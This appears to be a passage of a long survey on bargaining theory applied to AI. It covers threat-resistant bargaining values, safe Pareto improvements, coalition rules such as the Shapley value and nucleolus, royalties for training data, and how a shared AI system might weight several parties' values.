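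### What the ROSE value does and does not resist

Diffractor proved that a specific class of threats doesn't affect the ROSE value. Suppose every party gets buttons that destroy the others' utility, and can press them alongside any other move without losing any utility itself. The division stays the same however much damage the buttons can do. The parties also reach the largest possible total, and nobody gets less than it could guarantee itself alone. These results hold for any number of parties.

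The proof does not cover conditional threats, in which the harm depends on how the other party responds. Suppose vendor 2 acquires a device that wipes out vendor 1's earnings if vendor 1 also comes to the beach. When vendor 2 has the initiative, it can now get vendor 1 to work at the airport without paying it to move, and extracts $200 instead of $140. This raises vendor 2's ROSE value from $120 to $150, a gain of $30, compared with $80 under the coco value. According to Diffractor, the value of a threat under ROSE depends on what the threatener gains from the other party's compliance, and no longer on the harm. That is an improvement, but many real threats are conditional, including most threats of sanctions.

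It is also unclear whether the ROSE value is the only reasonable rule of its kind. Diffractor proved from simple axioms that it is unique in cases where one party can act and the other can only pay. When both can act, the available proof needs axioms that Diffractor does not find fully satisfying.

If the parties have no currency that they both value linearly, Diffractor uses an imaginary one. At any efficient outcome, the slope of the payoff set's edge gives an exchange rate between the parties' utilities. A *ROSE point* is an outcome that the ROSE value would select at that outcome's own exchange rate. In a simple bargaining problem, it is where both parties fall short of their maximum gains, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution defines them, by the same amount in the imaginary currency.

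The table applies this to the original 100-unit project, in which P's utility is the square root of its share.

| No-deal outcome | Units to L under Nash's solution | Units to L at the ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state gets anything | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| L can earn 40 units alone | 80 | 73.3 |
| Sabotage that hurts P more than L | 78.7 | 55.6 |

L still benefits from a project it could run alone, because that option limits how much P can ask for. It gets nothing for being able to sabotage P. Gauthier's proviso draws a similar distinction on moral grounds, but here it follows from the mathematics of the rule.

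But there may be several ROSE points. The shared AI system from the earlier example, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), has three: (0.75, 0.75), (0.83, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.83). L would favour the second and P the third. Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining to choose among them, but has not proved that such rounds would lead to a single answer. This is a serious gap for a system that has to follow one set of values.

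### Dealing with a different idea of fairness

With so many rules available, two parties may each sincerely follow a different one. Suppose P thinks an even split of 100 units is fair and L offers P only 40. If P always accepts such offers, L has no reason to make better ones, but if P always refuses, they lose the whole project over a disagreement about 10 units.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that P accept with a probability just under 5/6. L would keep 60 units if P accepted, so its expected payoff is slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 units, which is what it would get from an even split. L therefore cannot gain by making the low offer, but if it makes the offer because it believes 60–40 is fair, the two still reach a deal most of the time. P's own expected payoff is about 33 units. If L offered only 20, P would accept with a probability just under 5/8, because L would keep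 80.

P also has to consider what L can do after a refusal. If L could earn 20 units elsewhere, refusal would hurt L less, and P would have to lower its probability of accepting the offer of 40 to just under 3/4. If L were sure that another supplier would accept the same offer, P could not deter L from making it, even by always refusing.

The rule does not determine what is fair, so P has to bring its own standard, which could come from any of the bargaining solutions. P also has to be willing to let a random draw destroy a deal it would rather accept. That may be tolerable in a series of small contracts, but a government would find it very hard to turn down a treaty against a dangerous AI race because of a one-in-six draw.

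### Threats between value systems

When parties disagree about values, a threat can target whatever the other side cares about most. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives a fairly hopeful account of how people with different moral views might share the future through trade. For example, people with ordinary moral views might be satisfied with a flourishing Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, could have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

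Threats could spoil this. In the essay's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

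The damage from threats depends on how a moral view weighs bad outcomes against good ones. Suppose 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats and the rest go into making good lives. On a view that counts each unit of suffering as 100 times as important as a unit of happiness, the harm outweighs all the good. Forethought also considers views on which goodness has an upper limit and cannot offset badness. On these views, the good in a very large future would reach its limit while the harm from threats kept growing. Because most of the views it examines are vulnerable to threats, Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even if this requires considerable sacrifices.

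Forethought adds that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system that reliably prevented threats would help, but Forethought doubts that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. Forethought acknowledges that it has not studied threats in depth. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because they worry that discussing threats could make them more likely.

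Threats are a worse problem when they target what people value than when they target their money. A threatener can take only as much money as the target has, but someone who cares about every animal can be threatened with harm to any of them. If designers weighted each party's values in a shared AI system by its bargaining power, and counted threats as part of that power, people with broad concern for others could end up with less influence because of that concern.

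### Making failed bargaining less harmful

A *safe Pareto improvement* leaves the parties' demands alone and reduces the harm if those demands turn out to be incompatible. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, has a research agenda on it. The agenda defines it as a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

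The Center mainly worries that AI systems may be able to make commitments they cannot take back. Two systems might each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Neither could then give way, so they would fight. A safe Pareto improvement could replace the fight with something less destructive, though it would not settle who was entitled to 60%.

One method is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose an AI system negotiates for P, and L might threaten P's hospitals. P could design the system to treat the loss of a worthless file as equally bad as damage to the hospitals. L could then extract just as much by threatening to delete the file, and would prefer that threat if deletion was also easier for L. If the talks failed and L carried out its threat, P would lose only the file.

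Another method is a *renegotiation program*. Each side makes the same demand it would have made without the program, but if the demands clash, each proposes a less harmful outcome. If the proposals match, they take that outcome. In the agenda's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence and the other demands 80%. These demands are incompatible, so the second system would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both would still try to seize control, but without the device.

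The advantage is that the parties do not need to agree on what is fair. Nor does the party with the stronger threat have to give up its leverage. But several difficulties remain:

- The parties may prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one.
- If conflict becomes less costly, each party may make larger demands. The other will then refuse to take part unless it can be confident that this won't happen.
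- Earlier choices may rule the method out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a conflict began when no human could be reached, the system would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal.

The agenda describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that partly answers the first difficulty. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe and can verify, each party has an incentive to use a kind of renegotiation program that leaves neither worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it thinks the stakes justify work to make this more likely.

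### Why would a party that can threaten agree?

If L alone has a costless weapon, it gets 80 units under the coco value and 60 under the ROSE value, so it seems to have no reason to accept the ROSE value. Moral objections to rewarding bargaining power may persuade an arbitrator, but they don't give L a selfish reason to comply.

Formal work on repeated bargaining strengthens this objection. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) models two parties who act and make offers in every period until they sign a binding contract. Each party has a small chance of being inflexible, which means it follows a fixed strategy regardless of its interests. As that chance approaches zero, a rational party can secure almost all of the share that Nash's theory of threats would give it. It does so by imitating a bargainer who always demands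 that share and carries out Nash's threat in every period until the other party gives in.

The threatener in this model does not have to convince anyone that it will punish them later, because the harm has already begun. Tariffs and export controls often work this way. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, likewise find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in long-running relationships than in Nash's original two-stage model.

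Diffractor replies that a threat chosen only for its effect on the other party works only if that party gives in. If P reliably refuses to pay for protection from L's weapon, L has wasted the money it spent building it. If talks sometimes fail, L will also wish it had chosen a fallback that served its own interests. A commenter on Diffractor's post objects that L can commit in advance too. In the game of chicken, a driver who can choose any policy may do best by always driving straight. If L commits to carrying out its threats and P commits to ignoring them, they end up in the conflict both wanted to avoid. Refusal therefore works best when P can make it known before L builds the weapon.

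Timing also affects whether L would accept a threat-resistant rule. In the example with weapons that cost 5 units, L gets 55 units if both states arm and 60 if they adopt the ROSE value and neither arms. L should accept the rule if it expects P to match its weapon. But if L expects to remain the only armed state, it can expect 75 units from refusing. The best time to agree on such a rule is probably before either state knows whether it will have that advantage. Once they know, a safe Pareto improvement is easier to propose, because L can keep its 75 units and still prefer that failed talks do less damage.

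## Three or more parties: coalitions, and who counts as a stakeholder

Two parties must both agree to make a deal, but when there are three or more, some may be able to go ahead without the rest. Suppose a lab, a chip maker and a data holder can make 120 units of money together. The lab and the chip maker could make 60 without the data by building a weaker system. No other pair or single party can make anything.

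Each party would get nothing alone, so if they all value money linearly, Nash's product of gains is largest when each gets 40 units. This calculation ignores the 60 units that the lab and the chip maker could make as a pair. It would give the same answer if the pair could make 110, even though the two would then leave rather than accept 80 between them.

A *coalition* is any group of parties that can make a binding agreement, and its *worth* is the total payoff its members can get without the other parties. Most of the theory assumes transferable utility, which means members can divide that total however they like.

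### Divisions that no group would leave

A coalition *blocks* a division if it could give every member more by leaving. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. In the example, a division in the core must give the lab and the chip maker at least 60 units between them, and nobody less than zero. The even split is in the core because the pair gets 80. Giving all 120 units to the lab is also in the core, since the others can make nothing without it. The core usually doesn't narrow the choice to one division.

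The core can also be empty. Suppose there are 120 units to divide among three parties, and any pair could make 90 on its own. Each pair would then have to get at least 90, or at least 270 across the three pairs. That sum counts each party twice, so the parties would need at least 135 units in total, more than the 120 available.

In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) start from axioms close to Nash's and derive a rule that maximises the product of the parties' gains among the divisions that no coalition would block. Like Nash's rule, it measures each party's gain by subtracting what that party could get alone. A larger coalition's threat to leave affects the result only if the coalition would otherwise carry it out. The split in the original example therefore stays even. If the lab and the chip maker could make 90 units without the data holder and divide them in any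 way, the rule would give them 45 each and leave the data holder 30. Vohra and Ray describe the rule's ethic as getting as close to equal payoffs as possible without driving any coalition away.

They also ask which threats are credible. In their full theory, a breakaway pair divides its own proceeds by the same rule. If every pair can make 90, any breakaway pair would split it 45–45. A division of 45, 45 and 30 is then stable even though the core is empty, because the party with 30 would like to leave but neither of the others would gain by joining it. The theory does not determine which party gets the 30.

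### The Shapley value and the nucleolus

Under Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule, each party gets its *Shapley value*. This is the average of what its arrival would add if the parties joined one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Lab | Chip maker | Data holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, chip maker, data holder | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Lab, data holder, chip maker | 0 | 120 | 0 |
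| Chip maker, lab, data holder | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Chip maker, data holder, lab | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Data holder, lab, chip maker | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Data holder, chip maker, lab | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 20 |

For *n* parties, the value of party *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

The sum covers every coalition *S* that includes *i*. Here *v*(*S*) is the coalition's worth and *s* is its number of members. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which *i* comes right after all the other members of *S* and before everyone outside it.

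Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms, which Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the worth of the full group.
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- Linearity: a party's payment from two projects combined is the sum of its payments from each, and doubling every worth doubles every payment.
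- *Null player property*: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

The example shows why these axioms leave only one answer. It can be split into two projects worth 60 units each, one that needs only the lab and the chip maker and one that needs all three parties. The data holder adds nothing to the first project, so the lab and the chip maker get 30 each from it. Each party gets 20 from the second. In total, the lab and the chip maker get 50 each and the data holder gets 20. The general proof splits every problem into pieces like these, some of which may have negative worth.

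David Schmeidler defined the *nucleolus* in 1969. A coalition's gain from staying is what its members get minus what they could make by leaving. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest of these gains as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Under the even split, the lab and the chip maker together get only 20 units more than they could make as a pair. Under the Shapley value, the data holder gets only 20 more than it could make alone. The nucleolus gives the data holder 30 and the others 45 each, so the data holder and the pair both gain 30 by staying, and neither gain can rise without lowering the other.

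| Rule | Lab | Chip maker | Data holder | Pair's gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, three parties | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Nucleolus | 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

All three divisions are in the core. The nucleolus is always in the core if the core isn't empty, but the Shapley value may not be. Suppose a lab can make 120 units with data from either of two holders who have the same records. The Shapley value gives the lab 80 units and each holder 20. The lab and one holder then get 100 between them, but they could make 120 without the other holder. The only division in the core gives everything to the lab, because each holder would undercut the other. Paying for average contribution can conflict with stability when the contributors are easy to replace.

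These rules account only for what coalitions can produce. When coalitions can also harm one another, the many-party versions of the coco and ROSE values apply instead.

### Parties that contribute nothing

If a poor country has none of the chips, data or capital that an AI project requires, its Shapley value is zero, however great its need. The same is true of animals and people not yet born, who may live with the results for centuries but cannot supply or withhold anything. The core also gives these groups nothing, because the contributors could form their own coalition and keep the entire gain.

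Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues argue that the null player property contains a moral judgement many people would reject. Citing Rawls and Sen, they note that need, vulnerability or simply belonging to a society may also justify a share. Taken literally, the property would justify excluding unemployed people from social security.

They replace it with a weaker axiom, *null player neutrality*. Under this axiom, adding a project to which a party contributes nothing may change that party's payment, but only by an amount determined by the project's total worth. The rules that satisfy this axiom along with efficiency, symmetry and linearity are exactly the mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split. The next table extends the example with a country that contributes nothing. It also includes the *solidarity value*, proposed by Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik in 1994, which pays each newcomer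 the average of what all the members, including itself, add to the coalition at that point.

| Rule | Lab | Chip maker | Data holder | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% Shapley value, 20% equal split | 46 | 46 | 22 | 6 |
| Solidarity value | 35.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The axioms don't determine the mixture, and they even allow a negative weight on the equal split, which would require the country to pay the others. Purely self-interested contributors would also reject any rule that pays the country, because they could make 120 units without the country. A payment to the country therefore has to come from a law, a tax or the contributors' own moral commitments.

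The null player property also stops parties from gaining by inventing claimants. Under an equal split, the lab could register ten subsidiaries that do nothing and collect ten more shares. A rule that gives shares to non-contributors therefore needs a test of who counts. One test is whether the claimant's life can go better or worse, which would include people and many animals but exclude subsidiaries. Future people are harder to include in an equal split because nobody knows how many there will be, and the project may affect the number.

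Another reply is to keep the property but question whether these parties contribute nothing. Many poor countries have minerals, markets, skilled workers or votes in international bodies. A country that could build a dangerous system contributes something by agreeing not to.

Legal rights also create contributions. Suppose the country could lawfully veto the project because it would bear some of the risk. No coalition could then go ahead without it, and the Shapley value would give 35 units each to the lab, the chip maker and the country, and 15 to the data holder. The country's share would rise from 0 to 35 although it produces no more than before. Trustees could hold a similar veto for animals or future people, but someone would have to appoint them and decide what their clients' interests are. We therefore can't use the Shapley value to decide who deserves a say, because the result depends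 on who already has one.

### Which contributors to count

Past researchers raise a similar problem. If the project depends on their published work and they count as one party, they also get 35 units. But the lab can use that work without asking them, so they add nothing to what a coalition can make today. They become as essential as the lab if we value any coalition that excludes them as though they had never done the work.

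The second reading fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument that every invention draws on centuries of shared knowledge. But this reading gives no obvious place to stop counting contributors, since the researchers depended on their teachers, and the teachers depended on the people who grew their food. If everyone in this chain is essential, the Shapley value gives each of them an equal share.

The result for the people who wrote the training data depends on how easily other work could replace theirs. In each row of this table, the data add 60 units to what the lab and the chip maker can produce.

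| Who supplies the data | Each supplier | All suppliers | Lab and chip maker, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Ten authors, each adding 6 units | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Ten authors whose work is useless unless combined | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Two holders of identical data | 5 | 10 | 55 |

People who write ordinary web text are probably more like the holders of identical data, because a model can learn much the same thing from many pages. A publisher with the only records of a rare disease has a stronger claim.

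### Splitting and merging

When all the data are needed, ten authors get 50 units between them and a single holder gets 20, so a holder could gain by splitting into ten. Nash's solution creates the same incentive. Suppose two parties divide 100 units equally, and one then insists on bargaining as three parties, each of which has to consent. Each of the four parties now gets 25 units, so the one that split raises its total from 50 to 75. A company might do this with its subsidiaries, or a federation with its provinces.

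Conversely, parties can reduce their combined share by merging. This is called the *joint-bargaining paradox*, or Harsanyi paradox, because people usually expect unity to help. If three parties bargain as one against a fourth, their total falls from 75 units to 50. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but can in other situations. For example, the two holders of identical data would raise their joint Shapley value from 10 to 20 by merging, because they would no longer compete with each other.

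Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, removes the paradox in *convex games*, where a party always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. In this model, people who join a group keep the same chance to make proposals as everyone else. This gives a Shapley value weighted by group size, so the three united parties keep their 75 units. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, had earlier linked weights in Nash's solution to copies of the same bargainer.

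Weighting parties by size lets them merge without losing bargaining power, but a party can still gain by claiming more members than it has. Size therefore needs to be measured in units that parties cannot multiply at will.

### States or persons

It is harder to increase the number of people than the number of companies or provinces. Suppose two states, with 10 million and 90 million inhabitants, divide 100 units equally among the parties. If the states are the parties, each gets 50 units, so the smaller state gets nine times as much per person. If individuals are the parties, the smaller state's people get 10 units in total and the larger state's people get 90.

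Counting people is easier to defend as a recommendation than counting countries. The claims based on health, education and unequal birthplaces belong to people, and someone's need is equally urgent whichever country they live in. But some arguments for sharing concern countries rather than people. One is based on technological self-determination, and some of the costs of achieving it may not depend on a country's size.

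States are the better units for a forecast, because they control export licences and sign treaties, while one citizen's refusal rarely stops a project. As a compromise, states could bargain with weights based on population. Suppose two states can make 100 units together, and the smaller has a tenth of their combined population and could make 20 units alone. It would keep those 20 and get a tenth of the other 80, for a total of 28. Population weights still would not ensure that either government passed its share on to its people.

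### Royalties for training data

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, use the Shapley value to divide royalties among copyright owners. For each output that a user pays for, the method has three steps:

1. Train a model on every possible combination of the owners' data.
2. Measure how likely each model is to produce that same output, compared with a model trained only on public-domain data. The logarithm of this ratio is the coalition's worth.
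3. Calculate each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero, and divide the royalties in proportion.

Wang and colleagues tested the royalty-sharing method on four painters, four brands' logos and five collections of text. An owner's share was largest when the output resembled that owner's work, and when a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the painters it drew on received credit. For logos of brands that no owner had supplied, such as Coca-Cola, the four owners got nearly equal shares. The researchers consider this the right result, but the shares always add up to the whole royalty pool, so owners who contributed almost nothing still divide all of it.

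The method assumes that likelihood is a good substitute for revenue and that owners are honest. An owner could inflate its share by copying its data or adding AI-generated images. The method also leaves open how much the developer should keep. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a party and treating any coalition that excludes it as worth nothing. The developer then gets half if the owners' contributions add up, but only a fifth if the model needs the data of all four owners.

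Computing the shares is difficult because four owners require 16 models and 20 require more than a million. Wang and colleagues think their scheme would work best with a handful of owners. Researchers can reduce the computation by sampling combinations or by estimating contributions during a single training run. Another obstacle, according to *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024), is that outsiders have no access to the data and training of large commercial models. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) still describes computation as the main hurdle, and studies a simpler scheme that pays a fixed amount to every creator whose own revenue passes a threshold.

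Estimates that take less computation may be too inaccurate for setting payments. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested two such methods on a music model trained on 22 artists' catalogues. To find each catalogue's true effect, they retrained the model 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time. The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand, and some artists got a positive score from one method and a negative score from the other.

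In their model, the best royalty rate is the accuracy of the estimate, from 0 to 1, divided by the artist's aversion to risk. With a risk aversion of 2, the best rate would be 50% if estimates were perfect, but it is about 2.4% at the accuracy they measured for the median artist. At most one of the 22 artists had scores accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee, and none of 100 artists did in a second experiment with written melodies and harmonies. The signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve by a factor of 25 to 40 to close half the gap between current and perfect attribution.

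These results depend on valuing a close match between payment and contribution. In the same model, a platform that cares only about profit always prefers a fixed fee. The test also measures what happens when one catalogue is missing from the full set, so it tests Shapley royalties only indirectly. Wang and colleagues point out that two owners with nearly identical data would both score close to zero on that measure. Even so, a fixed fee looks like the safer choice for most artists for now.

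### Makers and adapters of AI models

How the parties divide the gains can also change the size of those gains. *Fine-tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a company that makes a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as medicine. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The maker then chooses how good to make the model, and the specialist chooses how much to improve it. Each pays its own costs.

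Suppose revenue equals the final quality, and improving quality by *q* costs the maker *q*² and the specialist half as much. If the maker could dictate the split, it would take only two thirds of the revenue, because the specialist would do too little work for less than the remaining third. Nash's solution gives the maker about 38%, which raises the final quality from 0.67 to 0.81.

Laufer and colleagues find that specialists either contribute work, sell the model unchanged for a share of the revenue, or stay out. Even a specialist with much higher costs than the model's maker can get a share, because its field gets no product if it walks away. Dividing revenue by contribution can lead to a worse product than other splits. The Shapley value takes each coalition's worth as given, so it doesn't account for this effect.

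The model is easy to compute, and in a broad range of cases a specialist's strategy depends only on costs and revenue near the starting point. But it assumes that everyone knows the costs, that the parties agree on the split before investing, and that no party can reopen the deal. With several specialists, the efficient splits can form separate ranges, because a small change in terms may cause one specialist to drop out.

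### Climate coalitions

Climate agreements are an example of a deal that parties can benefit from without joining. Yu, van Ierland and colleagues (2017), in *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements*, simulated 12 world regions over 100 years. Regions that sign an agreement choose emission cuts to maximise their joint benefit, then use Nash's solution to share the gains. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

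Only small coalitions were stable when the disagreement point was a world without any agreement. Yu and colleagues tried equal weights, and weights based on patience, emission cuts, costs, exposure to climate damage and economic size. The most successful coalition used weights based on economic size and included the United States, China, Brazil and the richer Asian economies. It closed 23% of the gap in global welfare between having no agreement and having one that included everyone.

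The difficulty is that a region can leave a coalition and still benefit from the remaining members' emissions cuts. In a coalition of Russia, China and Brazil, Russia's payoff is about $837 billion with no agreement, but $885 billion if it leaves and the other two keep cutting emissions, so it will stay only for at least $885 billion. When Yu and colleagues guaranteed each member what it could get by leaving, and divided only the remainder, more than 190 coalitions were stable, some with six members, and the weights no longer affected which ones. The best of them, made up of Europe, China, India and the group of smaller economies, closed 36% of the gap.

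The simulation assumes that payments between regions cost nothing, that only one agreement can exist, and that a region that leaves does so alone. A computer can check all of the roughly 4,000 possible coalitions of 12 regions, but it can't check every coalition of the 193 members of the United Nations, because the number of those coalitions has 59 digits.

An agreement to slow a dangerous AI race would have the same weakness, because states that didn't join would also be safer. Access to chips, models or revenue is different because members can withhold it from outsiders. An agreement that combined safety rules with access could therefore remain stable with more members than one about safety alone, if outsiders couldn't get comparable technology elsewhere.

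## Weighing several parties' values inside one AI system

States or firms that could build rival AI systems might instead build one and run it together. They would then have to agree on how much weight it should give each party's values. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that if two nations find this too difficult, they will build separate systems. Separate development is therefore a natural disagreement point, and Critch fears that it could become an arms race with little time for safety.

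### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem by John Harsanyi narrows down what a shared system should do. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it for a system that acts on behalf of several parties with the same beliefs about the world. The system's policy is Pareto-efficient if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with weights that stay fixed over time. For L and P, the sum is:

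(L's weight × L's utility) + (P's weight × P's utility)

This is because lotteries between policies make the payoff set convex, so at any efficient point a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Every efficient split between L and P maximises the weighted sum for some pair of weights, even the split that leaves P with nothing, where P's weight is zero.

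### Where the weights could come from

A bargaining solution can supply the weights. L and P find the outcome that the solution selects, then calculate the weights from the slope of the payoff set's edge at that point. Under Nash's solution, each party's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain, because the solution balances percentage changes in the parties' gains. Dividing a change in a party's utility by its gain expresses the change as a percentage of that gain.

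In the 100-unit project, L gains 0.667 and P gains 0.577, so the weights are 1.50 and 1.73. A system that maximised 1.50 times L's utility plus 1.73 times P's would again give L 66.7 units and P 33.3. P's larger weight does not mean P has more influence. If we doubled all of P's utilities, its weight would halve and the split would stay the same.

Another approach scales each party's utilities to vary by the same amount, then adds them up. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses two versions. One gives every party the same range, as in the kindergarten example, and the other gives them the same variance, which measures how widely a party's utilities spread around their average. L's and P's utilities both range from 0 to 1, so the first version weights them equally. If we count every possible split once, P's utilities have the smaller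 variance, so the second version gives P more weight.

| Source of the weights | Weight on L for each 1.00 on P | Units to L |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.81 | 61.8 |
| Equal variance | 0.82 | 62.5 |
| Nash | 0.87 | 66.7 |
| Equal range | 1.00 | 75 |
| Nash, if L can earn 40 units alone | 1.12 | 80 |

Scaling by range or variance needs no disagreement point, but the weights again depend on which options the parties consider. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans do. The first three applications have these values:

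| Application | If all animals matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Fighting a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |

If the grant-maker finds both views equally likely, scaling them to equal ranges favours the disease project. Suppose a fourth applicant then proposes to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which is worth −50 on the first view and 0 on the second. Nobody would fund this, but it stretches the first view's range from 10 to 70. Rescaling therefore gives that view less weight, and the cash programme wins.

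Nash's solution switches in the same way if the disagreement point is the worst available result for each view. Excluding inefficient options can prevent the problem under both methods. Among states, however, L might still reduce P's weight by proposing a policy that is excellent for L and disastrous for P, since such a policy could be efficient.

### How much the exact weights matter

The weights can matter a great deal or hardly at all. If L and P both value money linearly, even slightly unequal weights give everything to one side. But when a shared system can offer each state 0.75, and favouring one state further would leave the other much worse off, the system will choose that compromise unless one state's weight is more than three times the other's.

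London and Mohseni (2025) show in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* how parties can sometimes move from the first situation to the second. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first they see only a dispute over how much each gets. After some thought, each realises which part matters most to them, the seeds for the arborist and the rind for the baker. Suppose each puts 80% of the orange's value on the favoured part and 20% on the rest. Halving the orange gives each of them 0.5, while trading the parts gives each 0.8. The trade also gives the highest weighted total as long as neither party's weight is more than four times the other's.

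London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection raises both parties' expected payoffs under Nash's solution, if it uses no resources and there is some chance that they will turn out to value the parts differently. These payoffs are averages over what the parties might discover, so both may not gain every time. The result suggests that states should examine what they want from a shared system before they argue about weights.

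Weights can also go out of date. If L and P calculate Nash's weights for the 100-unit project and keep them when the project grows to 200 units, P still gets only 33.3 units. A new bargain would give P 66.7.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about the facts. Critch and Russell show what happens when the parties disagree. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they have not seen yet. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

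Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, Bob is 90% sure it is green, and each values the whole cake at 30 and half at 20. If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

No fixed weights can produce it. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds, the robot halves it, and above two thirds, Alice gets it all. The weights have to change with what the robot sees:

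1. Give Alice and Bob equal starting weights.
2. When the cake turns out to be red, multiply each weight by the probability that person gave to red. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's.
3. Compare the options, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20.

Critch and Russell prove that under any efficient policy, the system judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards parties whose beliefs better predicted the system's observations. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and Harsanyi's theorem applies.

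The shift could become extreme in a system that makes many observations. If L gave each of 50 observations a probability 10% higher than P did, L's weight relative to P's would grow by a factor of about 117.

The 27 units that Alice and Bob each expect also depend on at least one of them being badly wrong. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them only 15, which is less than the 20 they could have for certain. The bet therefore gives them a good reason to sign the deal, but gives an arbitrator a weaker reason to recommend it. A poor state with few forecasters might lose most of its say over a shared system's values because its predictions were less accurate, which has little to do with how much say it deserves.

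Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If L and P shared their evidence first, they might have much less to bet on.

### Whether the loser would stand by the deal

Once Bob sees a red cake, he would rather have half of it than honour the agreement. Critch and Russell note that these contracts help only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the system has settled the bets. This resembles the commitment problem between F and G, but new information is enough to cause it, even if no party grows stronger.

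A state that had lost most of its weight might withdraw its data centres or funding and start its own system. The parties could reduce this risk by limiting how much anyone can lose. Suppose that one observation settles the bet for a long series of cakes, and that either Alice or Bob could leave and secure a utility of 10 per cake. The robot could split every second cake equally between them and give the others to the winner. The loser would then average 10 and the winner 25, and before the observation each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. This limit halves the benefit of betting, but the loser no longer gains by leaving.

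Critch and Russell leave for later work the case in which the parties keep some control over the system. States would likely keep some control, and they could also influence what the system observes.

### Bargaining among moral theories

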